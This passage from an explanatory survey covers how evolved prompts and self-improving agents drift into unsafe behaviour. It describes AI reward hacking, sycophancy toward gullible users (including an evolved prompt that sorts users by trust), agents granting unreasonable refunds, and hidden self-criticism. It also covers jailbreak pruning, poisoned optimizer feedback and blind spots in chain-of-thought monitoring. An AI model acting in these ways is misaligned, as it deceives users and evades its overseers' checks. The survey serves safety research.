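Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.75 would increase accuracy by eight points, about four questions on a fifty-question test, but it would also increase unsafe replies from 10 to 30 out of 150. Few developers could say in advance why 0.50 was a better choice than 0.75, so it helps to see the prompts before choosing.

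How the search alternated between goals also mattered. On the animal task, Sinha and colleagues found that average safety across all the prompts found during the search was 78.5% when they worked on each goal until progress stopped, 40.7% when they optimised the goals separately and then crossed the results, and 4.6% when they switched goals after every step. On sentiment analysis, all three schemes exceeded 99%. One difficult task is weak evidence for ranking the schemes, but it shows that optimising for safety during part of the search does not guarantee a safe result.

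A safety score built only from harmful requests has another weakness, because a prompt can raise it by making the model refuse more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it tells safe requests from unsafe ones. The analysis uses signal detection theory, which in its standard form measures the second ability as

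```
d' = z(refusal rate on unsafe requests) − z(refusal rate on safe requests)
```

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. A model that refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d' of 2.12. If a new prompt raises the first rate to 95% and leaves d' unchanged, the model will refuse about 32% of safe requests. A search needs a score on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to notice this cost. A sentiment test contains few of those.

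### Safety drift in agents that revise themselves

Some agents rewrite their own instructions, memory or procedures while they work. The model's weights can stay fixed, as in prompt evolution, while the agent saves what it has learned as text or code for later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour.

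In one experiment, a coding agent attempted a set of real software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that worked. In another, a search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow (the sequence of model calls it makes) for ordinary programming tasks. The researchers then asked both agents for malicious code.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
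|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and then picked one. The selection step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, and when the request was for malicious code, more detail often meant more harm. The memory result is harder to explain because the main comparison is between an agent with stored strategies and one with none. The drop in refusals could come from the content of the strategies or simply from adding a lot of coding advice to the input. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as reference material only, attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

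They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe rate jumped. The rating measured customer satisfaction but left out the company's interests. The test used only ten queries at a time, so the timing of the jump is more convincing than its exact size.

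An agent can become less safe even if its experience contains nothing harmful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated household that stored experience only from benign tasks. In tests every 20 steps, attack success rose sharply early on and stayed high, and none of the models returned to its initial level of safety.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the evolution of a system prompt. Its simulated personal assistant could change either its instruction files, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. It received feedback on whether it had completed a task but never on whether it had acted safely. Each evolved assistant then faced the same later tasks as one that had not evolved.

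The evolved agents completed 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for the agents that had not evolved. They also failed the safety test on 316 of 720 tasks, while the others failed on none because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the evolved agent failed. Across all the task versions tried during the search, the evolved agents failed the safety test in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the others in 833 (24.3%). Even these figures probably exaggerate the difference, since the search revised tasks to produce it.

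When the agent could change only its instructions, it failed on 93 of 240 selected tasks. In many of these failures, a new rule containing words such as "always" or "default" overrode an earlier safety instruction. A rule that helped with one task had no limit on where it applied, and feedback on task completion gave the agent little reason to add a limit.

### Adding safety checks to skill evolution

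*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with and without safety signals. Agents learned skills from nine malicious tasks and nine related benign ones, then did three benign tasks in a new session that kept only those skills. Across 21 combinations of agent and evolution method, performance on benign tasks rose in 15, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. In 15 combinations, the agent also caused harm in the new session.

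Most of that later harm came from the malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced them with benign ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The household experiment found that agents became more likely to give in to attacks, while Mao's test measures whether an agent does something harmful during an ordinary task. Both results can be true because benign experience may weaken refusals without teaching an agent any particular harmful procedure.

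The same team then built SafeEvolve, in which a language model checks each new skill and can delete or narrow its unsafe parts. The program ranks stored skills by usefulness minus risk, a weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate, and removes a skill when its risk or record of harm passes a limit. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a repaired skill still works. For comparison, the researchers ran the same controls with the same budget but showed them only signals about usefulness. In the new session, the results for one agent, averaged over two evolution methods, were:

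| Controls | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Controls that ignored safety removed most of the harm and improved performance by nearly 19 points. Adding safety signals halved the remaining harm, from 12 tasks to 6 out of 150, but the share of tasks completed fell by 31 percentage points. The safety signals had a much clearer effect on how often agents retrieved unsafe skills, which matters if a later task would trigger the harm. Without its removal limits, SafeEvolve caused harm on 5.3% of tasks and completed 60.7%, matching SafeEvolve-UP on harm and outperforming it, though it retrieved unsafe skills more often, on 17.3% of tasks. Much of the performance lost by adding safety signals in this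 experiment therefore came from how the program acted on the risk estimates.

### Corrupted feedback

The experiments so far assume that nobody has tampered with the feedback. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested what happens when an attacker does. GPT-4.1 was both the executor and the optimizer model. Starting from "You are a helpful assistant.", it revised the prompt 50 times, using ten requests each time. In most runs, all ten were harmful. The researchers measured how often the model complied with 300 other harmful requests, which was 7% to 8% of the time under the starting prompt. The table shows the change from that rate to the rate under the worst prompt found at any step.

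| Score and feedback | Change in attack success |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness, genuine | −0.02 |
| Helpfulness with less weight on safety, genuine | +0.16 |
| Correctness, genuine | +0.18 |
| Attacker controls the score | +0.48 |
| Helpfulness, weaker attack | +0.23 |
| Correctness, weaker attack | +0.48 |
| Helpfulness, weaker attack and highlighting defence | +0.07 |

The choice of score made a large difference even when the feedback was genuine. The first helpfulness score seems to have rewarded safe answers as well as useful ones. After the first batch of harmful requests, the optimizer model rewrote the prompt to put safety first, though its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. The correctness score rewarded safety less, and the prompts became more permissive. A developer could switch from the helpfulness score to the correctness score for good reasons and remove a protection without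 knowing it existed.

The weaker attack needed no access to the scoring model, but with the correctness score it did as much damage as full control of the feedback did in the other test. When only a tenth of the training requests were harmful, which is probably closer to what a deployed system would face, the rise under the helpfulness score was 0.10 instead of 0.23.

The highlighting defence marks which parts of the optimizer model's input come from users, so that the model can tell them from genuine feedback. It reduced the rise from 0.23 to 0.07, and the average helpfulness score was the same as without an attack. These figures describe the worst of 50 prompts, which may not be the one a search would return. Picking the worst also exaggerates the damage. With 300 test requests, chance alone could make the worst of 50 equally safe prompts appear worse than it was by up to about 0.03, so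 the remaining rise of 0.07 is probably real but overstated.

Highlighting can't help when an attacker controls the score itself, because the feedback does come from the evaluator and the optimizer model would still follow it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and flagging cases where they differ widely, but did not test this.

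## Whether evolved prompts state what they have learned

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by measuring something the search did not score. Reading the evolved prompt would take much less work, provided its text describes what it makes the model do. Biddulph and Carroll argue that it usually does, and they tested this by deliberately rewarding models for bad behaviour. They ran the study in summer 2025 at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Biddulph posted it in February 2026, and a revised version of the paper followed in June.

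### The argument from fixed weights

Prompt evolution does not change the executor model's weights, so everything the search has added must be in the prompt's text. That text is short enough to read in a few minutes, and it holds little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 600-token prompt holds at most about 10,000 bits. By comparison, training every weight of a seven-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight, can change 112 billion bits.

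Biddulph and Carroll also argue that, because the optimizer model writes ordinary prose, it should write an instruction in plain English to follow a bad strategy if it discovers that the strategy earns reward. This is a prediction about how language models write instructions and respond to them, so an experiment could prove it wrong, unlike the claim about where the change is stored, which holds by construction.

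They call methods of this kind legible learning, meaning that training stores its updates in a form people can read. They expect similar benefits when a search rewrites a scaffold, the program that calls a language model one or more times to complete a task. That seems right for short programs, but an expert would already need some time to understand the evolved ARC-AGI agent.

A commenter on the post saw a resemblance to an older proposal, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which deals with models that are trained on questions people can answer and are then asked questions people can't. Such a model may keep giving the answer a person would give, even when it has learned enough to give a better one. The commenter thought the older proposal was promising but underspecified, and knew of no experiments on it.

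Researchers usually look for reward hacking in a trained model by monitoring its chain of thought. This often works when a hack takes planning, as it generally does in coding tasks. But a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for a decision it can make in a single pass through its network, and Biddulph and Carroll think such decisions are more common in chat. Some models run without written reasoning. Reasoning can also drift into nonsense or, in some designs, take place in internal numbers instead of words. Even when monitoring catches a hack, there is no direct way to use it to remove that strategy while keeping the rest of what the model has learned.

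A monitor also sees reasoning only as tasks come in. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 chains of thought has less than a 10% chance of seeing a case, even if the model describes the behaviour in its reasoning every time. A reviewer can read a written rule in the prompt from the start. But this helps only with behaviour that the search wrote a rule for. A general instruction can have an odd effect on a rare input that neither the optimizer model nor the reader had reason to consider.

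### Three rewards with deliberate flaws

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings in which bad behaviour pays, and applied both GEPA and reinforcement learning to each.

The first, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One kind of hint is a fake Python script that appears to grade the response. The model is rewarded for giving the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer when there isn't, a design adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. A model that can answer 80% of the questions correctly, and whose mistakes never match the hint, would get an average reward of 0.40 if it ignored the hints. If it followed all of them, its reward would rise to 0.90, while its real accuracy would fall from 80% to 40%.

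In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. The model also receives "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show whether the user followed AI advice uncritically or was sceptical and checked it. The model earns reward by agreeing with the trusting users and debunking the ideas of the sceptical ones. If the two groups are the same size, a model that always agrees or never agrees gets roughly half of the available reward. To get all of it, the model has to work out who is gullible. Biddulph and Carroll meant this to capture how training on user feedback can cause sycophancy, since a trusting user may well give a high rating to an answer that a sceptical one would reject.

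In Word Chain, the model builds a chain such as ROCK → ROLL → DICE, in which each pair of neighbours comes from a common phrase ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"). It then has to criticise the chain. An LLM judge reads the criticism together with the chain, so a model that mentions a weak link gives the judge a reason to reject the chain. The model gets a higher reward if it confidently claims that every link is sound. Of the three flaws, this one is the most likely to arise by accident, because developers often let a judge read an agent's explanation along with its work. In the other settings, the researchers wrote the bad behaviour into the reward.

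### Prompts compared with chains of thought

Biddulph and Carroll compared the two methods across a range of hacking rates, because a model that rarely hacks has little hacking to mention. They checked whether the evolved prompts described the hack, and whether the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought.

In all three settings, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. The post on the study gives no percentages for this comparison, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

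The choice of tasks favours the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, because they expected the chain of thought to do worst there. On a coding task, where the model has to plan the exploit, the trained model's reasoning might reveal as much as an evolved prompt would. The result therefore supports reading prompts on tasks where the chain of thought reveals least, but it doesn't show which is better on other tasks.

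A prompt also has to describe the hack only once to warn a reader about every later answer, whereas a trained model writes a new chain of thought each time and may not always mention the hack. If it mentions the hack in one hacked answer out of five, a monitor that has to stop every bad answer will miss four fifths of them, but an auditor who reads the chains of thought for twenty hacked answers has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one mention. If it mentions the hack in only one out of a hundred, the auditor's chance falls to about 18%.

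In Targeted Sycophancy, reading more transcripts might not have helped much. The trained models' reasoning only sometimes showed that they didn't believe the user's delusion. It very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently according to trust, and those mentions were much less clear than the evolved prompt. An auditor could notice the pretence without learning which users were getting the false answers.

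In the same setting, the models with GEPA's prompt also explained the strategy clearly in their chains of thought, probably because they were following steps in the prompt. A developer who deploys an evolved prompt on a reasoning model may therefore be able to notice a hack in either the prompt or the chain of thought.

But a minority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking did not describe it. These are the dangerous ones, because an auditor who finds nothing wrong in a prompt's text can't tell whether the prompt is harmless or belongs to that minority. To rely on reading alone, an auditor would need to know how often it fails, and three settings built by the same two researchers provide only weak evidence of that rate in a deployed system.

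### A prompt that sorts users by trust

One of the evolved prompts from Targeted Sycophancy begins with a step called "Determine the Reality", in which the model searches the user's memories for signs of trust or doubt. Consulting a doctor or a lawyer, cross-checking facts and following building codes mark the user as a sceptic. Acting on advice without review marks the user as a believer. For sceptics, the prompt's stance is "The user's suspicion is a delusion, stress reaction, or cognitive error." For believers, it is "The user's suspicion is objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech."

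The prompt then lists vocabulary for each group: coincidence and pareidolia (the brain's habit of finding patterns in noise) for sceptics, and security reports and quantum effects for believers. In a sample reply, the believer is told that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and advised to buy signal-blocking pouches.

Anyone who reads this prompt will see that the model is supposed to give opposite answers to the same question, depending on how easily the user believes things. But the prompt contains no words like "flatter", "deceive" or "sycophancy", and presents the procedure as the way to match an "Expert". An automatic filter for suspicious words could easily let it through. Readers have to judge for themselves that the two stances can't both be true.

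Much of the prompt concerns presentation. It forbids section headers, requires bold type at the start of most paragraphs and fixes the wording of the greeting. The text alone doesn't show which of these instructions affect the reward. When Biddulph and Carroll automatically cut the instructions that didn't contribute to it, this removed the whole part on style.

The evolved prompts also revealed a part of the reward unrelated to sycophancy. They often contained an instruction to send sceptical users to a mental health professional, and the reward for these users did include a criterion that the response should "suggest talking to a human". The instruction is narrower than the criterion, since advice to call a friend would presumably also qualify. An evolved prompt describes one way to earn the reward, so a reader who mistakes it for the scoring rule may miss other ways.

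### Learning from a trained teacher

GEPA changes a prompt in a few large steps, while reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments to the weights. Biddulph and Carroll worried that GEPA would miss strategies that reinforcement learning finds. They therefore gave the optimizer model example transcripts from a teacher model that had already learned the same task through reinforcement learning.

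The teacher helps because a search can use only the behaviour that appears in its samples. If the executor model validates a user's delusion in 1% of its attempts, a batch of three attempts has a 3% chance of including a case, and twenty such batches have a 45% chance. Until a case appears, the optimizer model would have to guess that validation is rewarded. A teacher that validates delusions in 90% of its attempts provides an example in almost every batch. Promptbreeder's Lamarckian operator works on a similar principle, since it also starts from successful solutions.

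Examples from the teacher improved GEPA's results even when they left out the teacher's chain of thought. The method could therefore work with a teacher that doesn't reason in words, or whose reasoning nobody can follow. The sycophancy prompt refers to an "Expert" style, which suggests that it came from a search with a teacher, although the post doesn't say so. If the prompt did come from such a search, its instructions about bold type may be features of the teacher's answers that the optimizer model copied whether or not they mattered.

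Biddulph and Carroll claim in their abstract that a teacher combines the performance of reinforcement learning with the interpretability of prompts. In their post, they make the more modest claim that the teacher partly bridges the gap, and this fits the results better.

Developers can also use prompt evolution to study a model they have already trained, by making it the teacher and distilling some of its strategies into text. How far to trust the resulting explanation depends on how closely the prompted model matches the teacher. Suppose the original model earns an average reward of 0.40, the teacher 0.90 and the prompted model 0.75. The prompt then recovers 70% of the teacher's gain in reward, and the source of the other 30% is unknown. Even the 70% may come partly from a different strategy that earns the same reward. Comparing the teacher's and the prompted model's answers on new inputs,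 especially unusual ones, would test the explanation better than comparing their scores.

### Strategies that never reach the prompt

In two of the three settings, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Agrawal and colleagues had found that GEPA's prompts beat reinforcement learning on average, perhaps because much of GEPA's advantage in their tests came from tasks that involved searching Wikipedia, where the useful advice was easy to write down. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in language.

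If so, evolved prompts may be easy to understand partly because the search fails to learn whatever it can't put into words. Whether this is a problem depends on how a developer uses the prompt. A developer who plans to deploy it loses some performance but gains some protection, because a strategy that never got into the prompt isn't part of the deployed system.

The same failure is a serious gap for someone who uses prompt evolution to find out what reinforcement learning would teach a model. Biddulph and Carroll propose evolving a prompt in a training environment, reading it for exploits and fixing those before training any weights. In Hinted MMLU, the prompt could show that stray hints need to be removed from the data. In Word Chain, it could show that the judge shouldn't see the model's commentary. A prompt that describes an exploit is good evidence of a flaw, but a clean prompt is much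 weaker evidence that there are none, because reinforcement learning may still find an exploit that no optimizer model managed to write down.

Biddulph and Carroll believe that legible methods could improve a lot. They suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the optimizer model, training the teacher to explain what it has learned, and evolving scaffolds instead of single prompts. The optimizer model's weights aren't part of the deployed system, so training them doesn't affect the argument about storage. But if the training rewards only the prompts' scores, it gives the model no incentive to keep writing prompts that people can understand.

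A prompt can also fail to mention a hack because the executor model was already doing it before the search began. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked the model to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no self-criticism even before optimisation, so the optimizer model had no need to write an instruction suppressing it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this with a stronger instruction to "list as many reasons as possible" why each phrase might be invalid. A prompt then had to overcome this explicit request to raise the reward by suppressing criticism.

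The repair made the experiment work, but a deployed system has no such repair. If a model hides its mistakes in 70% of answers before the search and 75% afterwards, the prompt needs to explain only the five-point increase. A reader who finds nothing suspicious in the prompt could wrongly conclude that the system is honest. Similarly, the agents in Wahi's field report copied cached answers even though their instructions contained nothing about copying.

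Measuring the hacking rate under the seed prompt would reveal a habit like this if the auditor already knows which hack to look for. Biddulph and Carroll conclude that testing whether a training environment encourages hacking might require starting with a model that doesn't already hack. That may be difficult with current models, many of which have already gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

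### What the weights contribute

Because the model's weights stay fixed, everything the search learned is in the prompt, but reading the prompt does not necessarily show what it will make the model do. Promptbreeder evolved the one-word prompt "SOLUTION", from which a reader can learn almost nothing about how the model will approach a problem. The ability was already in the weights, and the search found a word that brings it out.

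The sycophancy prompt spells out much more, but it also leaves a good deal for the model's weights to determine. For example, if a user checks medical advice with a doctor but follows financial advice without question, both lists of signs apply, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them. The executor model may resolve the conflict consistently, but an auditor would have to run it to find out how. Another model could resolve it the other way, so a careful reading done for one executor model might not hold after the developer replaces that model.

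Wahi lists some prompt changes that are easy to spot, such as copied test examples, instructions to use outside tools and alterations to the required output format. A reviewer can often object to the text of these changes without predicting their effect. Other instructions are harder to judge, because the same words can interact differently with different inputs, and a readable edit can still make the system worse. Wahi also separates reviewing a proposed edit to see whether the text looks reasonable from reviewing the outputs it produces, which is still necessary after the edit is approved.

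The argument also depends on the weights staying fixed, and methods such as E-SPL change them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows how quickly a prompt can stop being a guide to behaviour once training changes the weights. In its experiments, reinforcement learning trains a model, called the sender, to change a receiver's beliefs, which it can do by acceptable or unacceptable strategies. The reward is the size of the change in belief.

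The researchers compared four set-ups, each with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One used a plain prompt. Another added definitions of all the acceptable and unacceptable strategies. The other two used the same definitions but first trained the sender on clean examples, written by its own base model in one and by GPT-5.4-mini in the other. The guidance had an effect at first, but this faded during training, and the model soon returned to the unacceptable strategies. The researchers conclude that knowing the right strategies does not prevent hacking for long if the reward stays the same.

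The experiment used handwritten prompts, so it doesn't test prompt evolution. But it shows how an auditor could be misled by reading only the prompt of a system whose weights have also changed. The prompt would fully describe which strategies are acceptable, while the model had learned to use unacceptable ones.

### Repeated searches and the part the prompt misses

A commenter on Biddulph and Carroll's post suggested running each search several times with different random seeds and checking whether the resulting prompts agree. If eight prompts out of ten describe the same exploit, the reward very probably encourages it. An exploit that appears in only one prompt may be a guess the optimizer model made, which survived by luck, but it is still worth testing.

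Repetition also reduces the risk that a hack goes unmentioned. If each search had a 70% chance of describing it, five independent searches would all miss it about once in 400 times. Real searches in the same environment aren't independent, because they share an optimizer model, an executor model and any difficulty those models have in describing a hack. The comparison would also have to be between the prompts' rules rather than their wording, since different texts can contain the same advice.

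Another suggestion in the comments was to measure what the prompt fails to capture. A researcher would run the model trained by reinforcement learning and the model with the evolved prompt on the same inputs, average each model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and subtract one average from the other. The difference should contain some trace of what the first model learned in training that the second did not get from the prompt. The researcher could then describe the missing part in words, add it to the prompt and run more rounds of GEPA.

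Interpreting such a difference requires another tool. One candidate is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), working with OpenAI's interpretability team, describe using them to compare a model before and after a fine-tuning that had gone wrong. They first select the features whose activity differs most between the two versions. They then strengthen or weaken those features while the model generates text, and an LLM judge grades the output to measure how much each feature causes the bad behaviour.

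The grading step would be essential for the commenter's proposal. Many features would differ simply because only one of the two models has a long evolved prompt, with instructions about bold type, in its input. Strengthening or weakening each feature would help separate those differences from the ones that affect what users see.

The commenter's other candidate was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a test in which a model changed its answer to suit the user, then justified the new answer in its chain of thought without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from that of a model that had not been sycophantic. Oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting that researchers had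 artificially altered the activations before any effect appeared in the text. The commenter wanted to apply one to an average difference between two models, which may be easier than judging a single answer. But an oracle that misses unspoken sycophancy is a poor choice for finding what a sycophancy prompt has left out.

The commenter saw an advantage in this loop over ordinary training against an interpretability tool, which can teach a model to evade the tool. In this loop, the tool's findings would only help to write a better prompt. That holds as long as the findings don't affect which prompts survive. If the search favoured prompts from which the tool reports little missing, it would be optimising the tool's report, and could improve that report by finding prompts that the tool misreads.

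## When the words do not reveal the effect

People can fail to foresee what a prompt will do because they can't read it, or because the model responds to a readable prompt in a way they didn't expect. Searches that choose tokens one at a time often return unreadable strings. Language models mostly write prompts in clear English, so an auditor of those prompts is more likely to encounter unexpected behaviour, which making prompts readable may do nothing to prevent.

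### Faithfulness and scrutability

The least readable prompts contain no words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of such lists that training has adjusted while the model's weights stay fixed, and most of them match no real token. To read a soft prompt, researchers replace each list with the nearest real token. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, point out that this produces gibberish, and that the model loses the whole gain in performance when it receives those tokens instead of the original numbers.

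They therefore set two requirements for a readable version. It is faithful if it captures what the soft prompt does, which a researcher can check by comparing the embeddings, the model's outputs or its performance on the task. It is scrutable if a person can make sense of it. Patel and colleagues measure scrutability by perplexity, using GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, to judge how natural the text is:

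```
perplexity(p) = exp( −(1/L) × sum over i of log P(p_i | earlier tokens) )
```

L is the number of tokens in the prompt. A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 XL's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary writing has much lower perplexity than random tokens.

A prompt made of real tokens is faithful by construction, because the text in the file is exactly what the executor model receives. Biddulph and Carroll's argument from fixed weights relies on the same fact. Whether the prompt is also scrutable depends on how the search generates it.

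### Strings of rare tokens

GCG looks for a prompt *q* that makes a chosen output *a* as likely as possible, so it minimises −log P(*a* | *q*). *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) describes each round.

1. For each position in the prompt, the program uses gradients to list the replacement tokens that look most likely to help.
2. It builds a batch of candidates, each with a replacement from the list at a randomly chosen position.
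3. It runs the model on the batch and keeps the candidate with the best score.

Nothing in this procedure favours readable text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them read as English. If many different strings can produce the output, nearly all of them will be unreadable.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) examines what these strings consist of. The researchers took ordinary prompts, sampled the model's continuations and used GCG to find strings that led to similar continuations. They did this with 17 open models and with a small model that used whole words as tokens, which they had trained on children's stories. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers."

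They then deleted one token at a time and measured how far the model's behaviour moved:

```
influence of token i = KL( full prompt ‖ prompt without token i )
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, estimated here from sampled continuations. One token usually had far more influence than the others. In the string about Bee and Dickie, the final full stop scored 16.23, "Bee" 2.75 and "dancers" 0.74. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the most influential token was most often punctuation. In the other models, it was most often a noun.

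Natural prompts follow the same pattern. In the original sentence about Tom, the full stop scored 14.80 and "Tom" 7.65. Melamed and colleagues attribute the influence of final punctuation to the way these models generate each new token directly after the last one. Deleting a full stop changes whether the next word should start a new sentence, which affects every continuation. A token can therefore have a high influence score without carrying the prompt's meaning. Deleting tokens one at a time can also miss a pair in which either token is enough to produce the effect, because the other remains.

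For the two models whose training text they had, Melamed and colleagues found that the optimised strings used rarer tokens than the natural prompts did. The strings also used their tokens more evenly. For one of these models, Pythia-1.4B, the strings scored 0.93 for evenness and the natural prompts 0.80, where 1 means that every token appears equally often. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that the model may have learned too little about rare tokens during training, so that these tokens give the search a stronger signal.

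A simple classifier could distinguish the optimised strings from natural prompts using only a few of the model's internal activations. But in most layers, setting those activations to zero had about the same effect on the strings as on natural prompts. The classifier can therefore detect an optimised string without showing how the string works.

### Better scores from deleted words

Some effective gibberish starts as ordinary text. PromptQuine, the method in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025), deletes tokens from a prompt made of worked examples. The starting population consists of copies of the same prompt, each with a mask of ones and zeros that records which tokens remain. A mutation deletes one to four tokens by changing their mask values from one to zero. The search can't add tokens or change their order.

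The program picks parents by tournament, and only new prompts compete for places in the next population, which keeps the search from settling too early on one solution. A small set of examples provides the scores during the search. At the end, the program ranks the best prompts again on 200 validation examples. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* reports these average accuracies on six classification tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct, where a "shot" is a worked example:

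| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-shot, original | 69.6% |
| One-shot, with EvoPrompt's instruction | 73.6% |
| One-shot, with Promptbreeder's instruction | 75.8% |
| One-shot, pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5% |
| Four-shot, original | 72.0% |
| Four-shot, pruned by PromptQuine | 81.3% |

PromptQuine deleted about half of the one-shot prompt and still beat two methods that added an evolved instruction. Its average lead over Promptbreeder is under two points, so the more surprising result is that deletion alone works so well.

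Wang and colleagues give a shorter example from a simpler version of the search. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, scored 81.5% on a set of arithmetic problems with a well-known instruction to work step by step and be sure of the answer. It scored 86.7% when the instruction was pruned to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The purpose of the pruned prompt is easy to guess, but probably nobody would have predicted that worse grammar would raise the score by about five points. The researchers hypothesise that a few features of a prompt drive the model's answer and that some of the other words interfere.

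Pruning is also sensitive to details that a reader would ignore. The researchers repeated the search with three templates that differed only in features such as separators, spacing and minor wording. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%. In a separate test, they pruned two worked examples meant to make Vicuna-7B, an older open model, comply with harmful requests, and the success rate rose from 50.4% to 99.3%. A person comparing the two versions would recognise the harmful subject in both, but would see only that some words were missing.

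### Search as inference over readable text

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that gibberish appears because the usual objective asks only how well a prompt produces the answer. They add a second question, which is how likely the prompt is as a piece of text. Bayes' rule combines the two:

```
P(q | a)  ∝  P(a | q) × P(q)
```

P(q) is the prior, the probability that a language model gives to the prompt before anyone considers the answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best prompt is

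```
q* = argmin over q of  [ −log P(a | q) − log P(q) ]
```

Each token in an invented ten-token gibberish prompt has a probability of about one in a million given the tokens before it, compared with about one in a hundred in an invented readable prompt of the same length. Lower totals are better.

| Prompt | P of the answer | P of the prompt | Total without the prior | Total with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
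| Gibberish | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.11 | 138.3 |
| Readable | 0.3 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.20 | 47.3 |

The prior reverses the ranking, and the readable prompt would still rank higher if it produced the answer only once in a million attempts. An objective of this form can therefore favour fluent prompts that don't work.

The researchers don't search for a single best prompt. They draw samples from P(q | a) with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, in which a program proposes small random changes and sometimes accepts them. It replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, and it accepts the new prompt q′ with probability

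```
min( 1,  [ P(a, q′) × Q(q | q′) ] / [ P(a, q) × Q(q′ | q) ] )
```

P(a, q) equals P(a | q) × P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the chance of proposing q′ from q. The ratio of Q terms corrects for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than the other. The program starts from a question written by a reverse model, which the researchers trained on text with the tokens reversed so that it could work backwards from an answer.

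They tested this on 371 trivia questions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. An LLM judge compared the sampled question with the results of three gradient-based methods and chose the sampled one as the most plausible in 329 cases. The judge was told to consider how natural each question sounded, so this result partly measures readability again. For an original question about the most Wimbledon singles titles, whose answer is Roger Federer, the sampler produced a garbled but understandable question about a tennis award in 2018.

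The prior explains only part of the improvement. Even with the prior in its objective, GCG still produced strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" when it started from random tokens. Its prompts became far more readable, and broadly comparable to the sampler's, when it started from the reverse model's question. The prior makes a readable prompt the better solution, but a search that changes one token at a time may never reach it from a random start.

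BayesPrompt finds a readable question that might lead to the same answer as an unreadable string. This isn't a translation, because the question may work in a different way. Sometimes it isn't a good substitute either. For a question about the youngest Formula 1 champion, with the answer Sebastian Vettel, the recovered prompt asked about "the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the answer listed beside it is Lewis Hamilton. An auditor who used such a method on an unreadable system prompt would have to check that the readable version caused the same behaviour on many inputs, which is a harder test than matching one short answer.

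### Why an optimizer model usually writes prose

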